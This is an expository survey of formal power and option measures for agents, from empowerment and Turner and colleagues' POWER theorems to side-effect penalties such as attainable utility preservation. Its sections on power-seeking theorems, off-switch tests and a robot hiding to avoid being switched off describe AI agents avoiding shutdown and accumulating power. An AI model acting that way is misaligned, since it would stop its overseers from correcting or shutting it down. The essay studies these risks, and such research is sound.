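Each axiom sounds harmless. Together they leave only one possible ranking, which Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the "naive principle" of counting the options.

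The proof starts from the first axiom, by which the menus {a} and {b} rank equally. By the third, they still rank equally when both gain the same further options. Swapping one option for another therefore never changes a menu's rank, and since a series of swaps can turn any menu into any other of the same size, all menus of the same size rank equally. By the second axiom, going from one option to two is an improvement, and the third extends this to going from two to three, and so on, so a larger menu always ranks above a smaller one.

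For an agent that makes a single choice in a world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of options on its menu. The axioms therefore also support ranking states by empowerment, and anyone who rejects that ranking has to reject at least one axiom.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens the axioms to find which one makes the ranking ignore what the options are. If adding a second option may leave freedom unchanged but never reduces it, the only possible rankings are the count and a trivial one that treats all menus as equal. If adding the same option to two menus may also turn one menu's lead into a tie, counts with a ceiling become possible too, under which, for example, a fourth option adds nothing. All these rankings still ignore what the options are, and Foster concludes that the first axiom, about single options, matters most.

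That axiom conflicts with the work of the economist Amartya Sen. As Foster reports, Sen cares about people's real freedom to achieve "beings and doings they value and have reason to value". On that view, the number of options a person has doesn't determine how free they are. A person whose only option is a good job and a person whose only option is a terrible one both lack a choice, but they may not be equally free to live a life they value.

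Judging a menu only by its best option would be the opposite mistake. Foster describes Jill, a new graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. If only the best option counts, a society that offers Jill only civil engineering treats her as well as one that lets her choose it from many attractive careers. The other careers seem to be worth something, especially if Jill is unsure of her preferences and might later decide to teach.

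Foster then discusses Kenneth Arrow's proposal for handling this uncertainty, which is to give each of Jill's possible preferences a probability and average the value of her best option over them. If every possible ordering of the options is equally likely, this can reduce to counting the options again. For example, if each option's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best of k options is worth k/(k + 1) on average, which depends only on k.

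So counting is a defensible way to rank menus for someone who knows nothing about what is valuable. They would even welcome the million ways to suffer, because these raise the expected value of the best option from 2/3 to 0.999999. Turner and colleagues' average over goals has the same weakness in its basic form, which draws every state's reward from the same distribution. The example seems absurd because we know that suffering is bad. But of the two restaurants, the free one was better even though the diner's tastes were completely unknown. Empowerment ignores both the quality of options and how choices combine over time, and ignorance about values can excuse only the first.

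### Choosing what the sensor registers

A defender of empowerment can reply that the problem is the choice of sensor, since an agent doesn't need one that distinguishes arrangements of sand. *Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, measures an agent's influence over particular objects. In small grid worlds, agents guided by this measure chose suitable tools and learned faster than ordinary agents when rewards were rare.

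The reply works for the board of switches. If the sensor registers only which goal the person has reached, the board is worth 0 bits and the helpful policy scores higher. But to build that sensor, the designer has to know the four goals, or at least which features of the world they concern.

Adjusting the sensor works less well for suffering, because it can make the agent ignore a difference between outcomes but can't mark one outcome as worse than another. A sensor that gives the same reading for all million ways to suffer still registers suffering as a third outcome besides tea and coffee, so empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.58. The designer could remove even that increase by making suffering produce the same reading as tea, but the agent then couldn't tell a person in agony from a person with a cup of tea.

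Using empowerment as an objective therefore still involves some value judgments. For example, leaving health out of what the Crafter agent sensed was a sensible decision about what is good for the agent, but it didn't come from the definition of empowerment.

### Adding a goal

The other reply is to tell the agent what is valuable. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, start with an agent that has a task and ask how much empowerment it can keep while pursuing it. They use the action-value Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the action sequence a from state s and then behaves as well as possible. Goal-directed empowerment is the capacity that remains when the average value has to reach some minimum Q̄:

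max I(A; S′ | s), over all distributions p(a) with average Q(s, a) ≥ Q̄

The computation is the Arimoto–Blahut algorithm, modified so that an action sequence gains weight for being valuable as well as for having distinctive results. The parameter μ sets how much the value counts.

In one test, an agent crossed a 9-by-9 grid to reach a goal and lost one point per step. It moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. With μ = 0, the agent had the ordinary two-step empowerment, which averaged 1.93 bits, and the action sequences that produced this figure would score 1.78 points less than the best policy. As μ grew, both numbers fell towards 0. At intermediate values of μ, the agent still reached the goal but preferred to travel through open areas.

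The agent didn't always reach its goal. How cautious it was depended on a setting, μ. When the shortest route led through a narrow tunnel, an agent with μ = 0.03 stopped at the entrance, one with μ = 0.04 stopped one cell in, and one with μ = 0.17 went through. Catenacci Volpi and Polani compare the agents that stopped with one that isn't sure the goal it has been given is the real one and waits where it could still pursue another. They expect such caution to help when goals change often and without warning. That seems plausible, but the formula doesn't include any information about which other goals are likely.

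This measure can still count worthless options. Suppose tea and coffee are each worth 1 and each of a million ways to suffer is worth 0. The minimum applies to the average, so a distribution that usually picks a drink can include some suffering and still meet it. With a minimum of 0.9, the person has 3.36 bits, well above the 1 bit that the drinks provide. A minimum of 0.99 leaves 1.27 bits, and only a minimum of 1 removes the excess completely. The excess is smaller if the bad options are extremely bad. When each is worth −1,000, a minimum of 0.9 gives 1.003 bits.

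Options that are pointless but harmless are harder to exclude. If the person can trace one of a million patterns in some sand while the kettle boils, without making the drink any worse, every combination of a drink and a pattern is worth 1. Even the strictest minimum then leaves 20.9 bits, nearly all of which come from the choice of pattern.

A designer could use a coarser sensor to deal with the sand and a strict minimum to deal with the suffering. But the designer would then have specified which differences matter and what each outcome is worth, which is most of what goes into a utility function. Either change alone would stop empowerment from being task-independent, as Salge and colleagues meant it to be.

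*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* proposes weighting many possible goals by their probability, which brings values in without settling on one goal. Ways to suffer would then add almost no value, because hardly any plausible utility function favours them. But somebody still has to supply the probabilities, and if those favour no outcome over any other, the million ways to suffer count as valuable again.

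## Attainable utility: how well an agent could do at many possible goals

Weighting many possible goals by their probability requires a measure of how well an agent could do at each one. A state's attainable utility for a given utility function is the expected utility an agent would get from that state onwards if it pursued that function as well as it could. In a Markov decision process with a reward function R, this is the optimal value V*(s, γ). At γ = 0.9, the delivery robot's depot has a value of 9.47 under the original rewards and 9 under a reward function that gives 1 for every step that begins in the ditch. The second value is the same whether or not being in the ditch is the robot's actual goal.

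Averaging attainable utility over a probability distribution of utility functions gives a single number for the state. A designer can also keep the values for a few chosen goals separate, as attainable utility preservation does to limit side effects. The average uses the best course of action for each utility function, as if the agent learned the right goal before it had to act. An agent that never learned its goal would have to follow one course for all of them, so it would gain nothing from keeping other courses available.

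### A theorem about menus

Economists arrived at the same kind of average by studying how people rank menus. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered menus from which a person will later choose one item. Someone who is certain of their future tastes can judge a menu by its best item. For them, a restaurant that serves chicken and fish is exactly as good as the better of a chicken restaurant and a fish restaurant. Someone less certain may prefer the restaurant that serves both to either of the others. Kreps's axioms allow for such people:

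- The person can compare any two menus, and the comparisons form a consistent ranking.
- Adding items never makes a menu worse.
- If adding certain items to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has gained other items.

The third axiom says that if a diner gains nothing from adding a second brand of cola to a menu that has the first, they also gain nothing from adding it when the menu includes juice. This rules out someone who cares only whether a menu has at least three items, because adding an item to a one-item menu would make no difference to them, but adding the same item to a two-item menu would. Unlike Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, these don't imply that every new option is an improvement, so a million ways to suffer may add nothing to a menu of tea and coffee.

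Kreps proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks menus as if by the sum

V(M) = Σ max U(z, s)

where the sum runs over a finite list of possible future tastes s, and the maximum is over the items z on the menu M. Each taste contributes the value of its favourite item. One way to construct the tastes is as follows:

1. Complete each menu by adding every item that would make no difference to it. By the third axiom, adding them all together also makes no difference, so the completed menu is exactly as good as the original. Anything further would improve it.
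2. For each completed menu C, invent a taste that gives 0 to the items on C and a positive weight w(C) to all others. Under this taste, the best item on M is worth 0 if C includes all of M, and w(C) otherwise.
3. The sum for M is therefore the total of all the weights minus the weights of the completed menus that include all of M. Call the subtracted part the loss. A completed menu that includes M also includes M's completion, by the third axiom, so both have the same loss.
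4. Choose the weights from the best completed menus down to the worst. The loss of a completed menu is its own weight plus the weights of larger ones that include it. These larger menus all rank higher, so they already have weights. We can then choose the new weights so that menus of equal rank have equal losses, and lower ranks have larger losses. A better menu then always has a larger sum.

Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea but would most like to have both on the menu. Two tastes together reproduce this ranking. Under the first, coffee is worth 2 and tea 0, and under the second, coffee is worth 0 and tea 1. Adding the value of the best available drink under each taste gives 3 for the menu with both drinks, 2 for coffee alone and 1 for tea alone.

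The theorem shows only that the person chooses as if they were uncertain, not that they are. It also doesn't determine the probabilities, because a taste with probability 1/2 and a value of 2 for coffee contributes as much to the sum as one with probability 1/4 and a value of 4. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard models of this kind cannot separate tastes from beliefs, and separates them by letting the ranking of menus depend on observable circumstances. Average attainable utility has the same form as Kreps's sum, but someone still has to choose the distribution over goals.

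### POWER

Turner and colleagues apply the same idea to a Markov decision process. A state is like a menu of the policies the agent could follow from there, and the possible reward functions take the place of tastes. The obvious measure is the average optimal value, but it has two faults. It includes the reward for the agent's present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In the ditch, if rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, although the robot is equally stuck in both cases.

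Their measure, POWER, corrects both faults:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The average is over reward functions R. For a particular R, let rₖ be the expected reward k steps from now under the best policy for R.

1. Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward and leaves γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …
2. Dividing by γ gives r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so the next reward counts in full.
3. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into a weighted average.

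POWER is therefore the average reward per step that the agent can expect from the next step on. The ditch has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount rate.

The ditch also has the minimum possible POWER if every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. An agent can always ignore the reward function and follow a fixed policy, which earns the mean reward on average. POWER is therefore never below the mean, and it equals the mean where only one future is possible, as in the ditch. POWER also can't exceed the highest reward of any state, averaged over reward functions. It reaches that limit if the agent can get to any state in one step with certainty and stay there.

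Suppose an agent can choose among k terminal states, which it can enter on the next step but never leave, and their rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best reward averages k/(k + 1), as it did for Jill's careers. The chance that all k rewards are at most t is tᵏ, and the average best reward is 1 minus the area under this curve, or 1 − 1/(k + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 for one, two, three and four options, and each new option adds less than the one before.

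An example in an earlier version of Turner and colleagues' paper shows how the discount rate takes over the role of a horizon. From one state, the agent can enter either of two terminal states immediately, so its POWER is 2/3. From another, it must first spend a step in a passage, after which it can choose among three terminal states. The passage has an average reward of 1/2 and the best of the three final rewards averages 3/4, so the POWER there is

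(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

This exceeds 2/3 only if γ is greater than 2/3. At γ = 0.5, waiting for the third option gives 0.625, and at γ = 0.9 it gives 0.725. The measure doesn't require choosing a horizon, and it doesn't fluctuate as empowerment does for a robot that must alternate between depot and shop. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. So for a patient agent, with γ close to 1, moves that it can easily undo barely change its POWER.

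As γ approaches 1, the delivery robot's POWER approaches 7/12 without the ditch and 11/16 with a road to it. If the best circuit of depot and shop earns y per step, the better of y and a random ditch reward averages (1 + y²)/2. Since y² averages 3/8, the overall average is 11/16. Access to the ditch raises the robot's POWER, even though the ditch has the lowest POWER of any place on the map, because the average includes every reward function, and staying in the ditch is the best plan for 5/12 of them.

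### What the theorems prove

POWER measures how useful a state would be for many goals. Turner and colleagues' theorems address the separate question of whether agents with many different goals would go to that state. Earlier versions of the paper assumed that rewards were drawn independently from a single distribution. In the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, Turner and colleagues drop this assumption and count rearrangements of rewards instead.

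Suppose a robot comes to a fork. The left road leads to parking bay A, and the right road leads to a junction from which the robot can enter bay B or bay C. The robot can't leave a bay, and it maximises its long-run average reward per step. Any three different rewards, such as 0, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the bays in six ways. Left is best in the two where A gets the highest reward, and right is best in the other four.

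The proof for more complicated worlds uses swaps. If left is strictly better under some reward function, exchange the rewards of A and B. The robot can now get at B what it used to get at A, so right is strictly better. Each reward function that favours left thus has a partner that favours right, and those favouring left can never be in the majority. "Most" in the theorems means a comparison of this kind, among all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. The main results are:

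- At any discount rate, if the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most rearrangements. A copy means the same futures after some pairs of states have traded places.
- Under further conditions on where actions lead, an action that offers a copy of another action's options tends to lead to at least as much POWER, and is at least as likely to be optimal.
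- Agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in larger sets of long-run outcomes, and tend not to stay for ever in any one particular state.

The claim that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, which researchers often model as a single terminal state, comes from the last result. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward functions over the screens therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

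The theorems assume a finite number of states, a reward function that depends only on the state, and an agent that sees the full state and follows an optimal policy. They also require exact copies, and irregular randomness can make the copies inexact. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to policies whose value is always within some margin ε of the best. This works because an agent that falls only slightly short of the optimum has only slightly less POWER than an optimal one, so a large enough difference between two actions remains.

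Even for optimal agents, the route that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The first route is a detour for those goals, but POWER is an average, so a large benefit for a minority of goals can outweigh a small cost for the rest.

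### Which goals to average over

POWER depends heavily on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in it rewards only being in the ditch, the ditch has the highest possible POWER. Counting rearrangements avoids having to pick one distribution, since the ditch no longer has the highest POWER under most reassignments of those rewards. But the count weights every rearrangement equally, even though a delivery company is much more likely to reward deliveries than being in a ditch. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice.

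How much can we conclude from ignorance alone? Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studies agents that maximise expected utility over final outcomes. A "random agent" has a utility function from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no pattern of preferences, except that the agent can't be indifferent to everything. Each position gives the agent a set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. Tarsney compares four senses in which one position can be more powerful than another:

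| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| All the other position's lotteries, and more | More likely to choose it than the other |
| All of them, with room to shift a little probability from any outcome to any other | Almost certain to choose it |
| A copy of them with outcomes relabelled, and more | At least as likely to choose it |
| A relabelled copy, with the same room for shifts | More likely to choose it than the other |

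Many pairs of positions have none of these relations. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair and still predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

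Suppose an agent is easy to please and values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it can strike out the bad outcome, but only 11/12 if it can instead raise the probability of a good one. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 is hard to please, and it does better by raising the probability of its favourite, which gives 3/12, than by striking out an outcome, which gives 1/9. We could know nothing about which outcomes are good and still be dealing with either kind of agent. If the utilities are independent and uniform, raising a probability is better on average, at 0.568 against 0.545, but this already assumes a great deal about how demanding the agent is.

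POWER also depends on how the world is divided into states. Suppose the delivery robot has three actions everywhere, some of which may have the same effect, and its world includes a log of every action so far. Each possible history is then a separate state. The robot can add any of three entries to the log at every step, whether it starts in the ditch or at the depot. If every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, POWER is therefore equal everywhere. (The theorems cover only finite models, which rules out an endless log, but the formula for POWER still applies.) Empowerment has the same problem in Salge and colleagues' example of an agent that senses all its past actions.

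POWER is still useful with the log, because we can keep the original distribution and give the same reward to every history that ends in the same place. The depot and the ditch then have the POWER they had without the log. The log makes their POWER equal only if the robot is as likely to care about any detail of the log as about where it is. But a real world contains many traces of past actions, and a modeller has to decide which of these traces a goal could plausibly depend on. Giving more weight to simple goals might help, since few of them depend on one particular sequence of log entries, but that would be another assumption about values.

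### Options that the agent can't find

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They formalise the problem with an agent whose number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Half of them take it left, and the other half take it right. On the left, half of the actions lead to terminal state 1 and half to terminal state 2. On the right, one action leads to state 3, another to state 4, and all the others to state 5.

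With uniform rewards, ordinary POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will soon reach states 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly never find the two special actions. On the right, this agent can expect to reach only state 5, where the average reward is 1/2, so it does better on the left.

Their solution is policy-relative POWER. It replaces the best possible policy for each reward function with the policy that the agent would actually follow, and averages the results. At the start, this agent has three possible levels of knowledge:

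- If it knows nothing and acts at random, its policy-relative POWER is 1/2.
- If it knows everything except how to reach states 3 and 4, it can choose the best of three outcomes, which gives 3/4.
- If it knows all the actions, it can choose the best of five, which gives 5/6.

Learning therefore increases the agent's power even if the world stays the same, which neither the reachable-state count nor ordinary empowerment allows for. Attainable utility also suits the case of the person who can't solve a Rubik's cube. Its drawback is that somebody has to model what the agent would do for every possible goal.

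An agent's measured power still depends on the choice of reward distribution. Suppose a beginner can reliably find only the 3,502 positions within three turns of a given starting point. If every position has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of those 3,502 is worth 0.9997 on average, so the beginner is almost as powerful as an expert. If instead one randomly chosen position is worth 1 and all others are worth 0, the beginner can expect about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the expert can expect nearly 1, given enough time to collect the reward. The second distribution fits what people usually mean by being able to solve a cube.

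### From theorems to real agents

Turner and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power, but they conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems give little support to the further claim that such agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

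Thorstad's most persuasive criticism concerns the word "most" in the theorems, which counts rearrangements of a reward function. An agent with a fixed reward function has no reason to consider what it would do under a rearranged one. The count matters only if designers might easily give the agent one of the rearrangements, and designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values would count against helping her, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good reward functions but reply that doing so may be hard. They may well be right, but the theorems don't measure how hard it is.

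Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state might be a harmless activity such as counting sheep. At the fork with three bays, replacing bay A with ten such states would put the best of the twelve final states in Dreamland in ten twelfths of the rearrangements. By the logic of the theorems, entering Dreamland would then be best for most goals. If so, it would be easy to make agents retire. But a sensible agent might see the dream states as more or less the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

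The second answer seems more plausible. As with the action log, the result depends on which differences between states might matter for an agent's goals. One could reasonably argue that the differences between ways of staying active matter for more goals than the differences between dreams, but this is a claim about which goals are likely, and the theorems were meant to hold without such a claim.

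Thorstad also objects that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, is too simple a model for an agent clever enough to take over the world. This objection is more convincing against applying the theorems to trained systems than against the mathematics itself. The theorems concern which actions are best for a given reward function, however the agent works them out, but a trained system may not learn to pursue the reward used in training. Turner and a co-author describe the extension of their results to learned goals as speculation.

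Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. The four relations don't depend on the discounted rewards of a Markov decision process, and they cover some familiar cases. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed, and it also has other options. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. An agent that could gain power in the second sense in the table would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

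But most real choices close off some options while opening others, so the relations often don't apply. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every goal, and near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive, unless the agent already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to seek it. The conclusion therefore matters more for a world with one dominant AI system than for one in which many agents hold each other in check. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be worrying enough, but doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

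One agent can also gain power without others losing it. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers. Each would give way if anyone suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

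## Penalties on changes in attainable utility

An agent that maximises empowerment earns reward for being able to do more. Researchers have also used attainable utility in the opposite way, as a penalty. To prevent side effects, they give the agent an ordinary task and reduce its reward if it changes what it could attain. A robot whose only instruction is to carry a box across a room quickly will knock over a vase in its way, and its designers can't list everything it should leave alone.

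*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes design as a process in which designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does and repeatedly revise the function to improve it. This works only if the agent doesn't do something irreversible first, such as breaking expensive factory equipment. So the agent should preserve its ability to pursue the right goal even before anyone has told it what that goal is.

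Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write such penalties in a general form. At each step, the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A weight is more flexible than a ban. Making an omelette means breaking eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

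### Relative reachability

An obvious choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But once the way back is gone, this measure is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's access to every state. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of the average of γᴺ

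where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over all |S| states y

Suppose the delivery robot is at the depot, where it could also have stayed, and γ = 0.9. Each column below gives the reachability of every place from one possible position.

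| Target | From the depot (baseline) | From the near shop | From the ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Near shop | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Far shop | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Ditch | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Average loss | – | 0.07 | 0.70 |

The penalty for driving into the ditch is therefore ten times the penalty for driving to the shop. Without discounting, there would be no penalty for the trip to the shop, because the robot can undo it.

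Reachability uses the best policy for each target state, so it measures how well the agent can aim for that state, not just whether it might end up there. With γ = 1, it is the highest probability of ever reaching the state under any policy. This is similar to the terms in the sum of best probabilities that lies between empowerment and the reachable-state count.

Attainable utility includes this measure as a special case, in which each state has its own reward function, giving 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and only losses count. For the two to agree, Krakovna and colleagues require that the agent cannot reach the state again later in the same episode. The best policy then collects the reward once, N steps from now, and its expected value equals the reachability. If the robot could wait at the depot and collect 1 at every step, its attainable utility there would be 10 at γ = 0.9,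 but the depot's reachability would still be 1.

Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a loss of empowerment instead and found that this would miss some side effects. If an agent destroys a vase but makes some other object available, one state becomes unreachable and another reachable, so empowerment can stay the same. Relative reachability compares state by state and so detects the loss. Earlier work on AI safety had also suggested keeping an agent's empowerment low, on the theory that more control means larger side effects. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment is too sensitive to how a designer encodes the actions. For example, whether a robot needs one action or three to press a button can decide whether the result falls within the horizon.

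### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ, which need not include the right one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the attainable utility for Rᵢ if the agent first takes action a and then pursues Rᵢ as well as it can, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses three formulas:

- PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
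- SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)
- AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The parameter λ sets the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the scale makes the size of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant, since doubling all of them doubles both sums.

The delivery robot example can use two auxiliary functions. One gives 1 for every step that begins at the near shop, and the other gives 1 for every step that begins in the ditch. If the robot can wait anywhere and γ = 0.9, its attainable utility after doing nothing at the depot is 8.1 for each function, so the scale is 16.2.

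- Driving into the ditch changes the two values to 0 and 9. The penalty is 8.1 + 0.9 = 9, or 0.56 after scaling.
- Driving to the near shop changes them to 9 and 7.29. The penalty is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, or 0.11 after scaling.

Unlike relative reachability, AUP also penalizes gains, such as the extra 0.9 that the robot could attain at the shop. It does so because people must be able to correct the agent, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better at pursuing the right goal. Suppose a robot is about to be switched off and could prevent this by hiding. A robot that is off can't pursue any goal, so hiding raises its attainable utility for almost every auxiliary function compared with doing nothing. AUP uses the absolute difference, so it penalizes hiding heavily, whereas a penalty on losses alone, which Krakovna and colleagues call a truncated difference, would not penalize it at all.

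Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains in attainable utility can discourage an agent from making changes that people want. A robot that repairs a bridge gains access to everything on the other side, and the penalty applies to that gain even if the robot's task was to repair the bridge.

### What counts as doing nothing

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. In Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Knocking the dish off the belt doesn't get the agent there any faster, but agents with a starting-state baseline did it anyway, under both relative reachability and attainable utility. Once the person eats the dish, every state that contains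 it is out of reach, and both measures penalize the agent for that loss.

The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the present with a world where the agent never acted. It failed in the Vase environment, where the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. In the comparison world the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With most versions of this baseline, agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

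The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. With this baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the rescue once, when it also collects the reward, and has no reason to undo the rescue. The baseline worked in both environments. In a third environment, Box, the shortest path irreversibly pushes a box into a corner, and a slightly longer path pushes it aside. Relative reachability and attainable utility led agents to take the longer path with every baseline. Difficulty of return, the simpler measure, failed with every baseline because pushing the box either way makes an exact return impossible.

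These results are averages over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes. Krakovna and colleagues chose one of eight penalty weights separately for each design and environment, using a performance score hidden from the agent. The results therefore show how well each design can perform with a well-chosen weight, which a designer who doesn't know the side effects in advance might not find.

Turner and colleagues tested similar choices in five small grids:

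- Options: reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner.
- Damage: reach a goal without bumping into a person who is pacing.
- Correction: leave an off-switch alone, even though it will end the episode before the agent reaches its goal.
- Offset: rescue a vase from a belt without putting it back.
- Interference: don't block a pallet on its way to a person.

The agents used 30 auxiliary reward functions that gave each state a random number between 0 and 1.

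| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
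| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The one-step version failed Correction because the off-switch takes effect after two steps, so an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step. Its attainable utility is therefore almost the same whether it disables the switch now or waits. If an auxiliary function gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, the unscaled penalty is at most 1 at the paper's discount rate of 0.996, whereas comparing staying on with being off would give 250. The full version compares taking an action and then doing nothing up to step nine with doing nothing throughout. Disabling the switch leaves the agent on, while doing nothing throughout leaves it off, so the penalty is large.

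Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it also uses the stepwise baseline and absolute differences. On this evidence, these design choices matter more than the change from states to reward functions. Even the results for a single design choice can depend on the implementation. In Krakovna and colleagues' version of the off-switch test, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline.

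The stepwise baseline also has problems. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee itself. Daniel Filan raised another case when he interviewed Alex Turner on his podcast AXRP in 2021. A robot opens the front door to go to the shops, and the wind will break a vase unless the robot closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase breaks if the robot does nothing, so closing the door counts as a change and is penalized. Looking further ahead penalizes the robot for opening the door as well, but still discourages it from closing the door.

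Turner chose the stepwise baseline partly so that people could respond to what the agent does without the agent undoing their response. But the formula doesn't distinguish people's responses from changes caused by the wind. Turner knew of no clean fix, and suggested that a good version of "doing nothing" keeps the agent able to pursue whatever goal people might give it later. That seems right, but then someone has to know which abilities matter before choosing the baseline.

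### Tests in the Game of Life

The grids had only dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead used SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. SafeLife has billions of states, and a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The researchers did not tell it to spare the green patterns, but they measured how much it disturbed them.

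It isn't practical to give each of billions of states a random reward and learn the resulting values. So the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain, then trained on its task with the penalty, which has no scaling term in this version. The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task alone.

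| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | higher | 28% |
| Remove cells | about equal | about 75% |
| Create cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Create cells, with random sources of yellow cells | 111% | 39% |

A cruder penalty on any difference from the initial state produced fewer side effects than AUP in two of the first three tasks, where little moves by itself. In the fourth, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. The penalty also applied when the agent pushed a crate and put it back later, which AUP penalized only slightly. AUP penalizes reversible moves less, and such moves also barely change a patient agent's POWER. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other in k steps, its attainable utility differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ),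 for rewards between 0 and 1.

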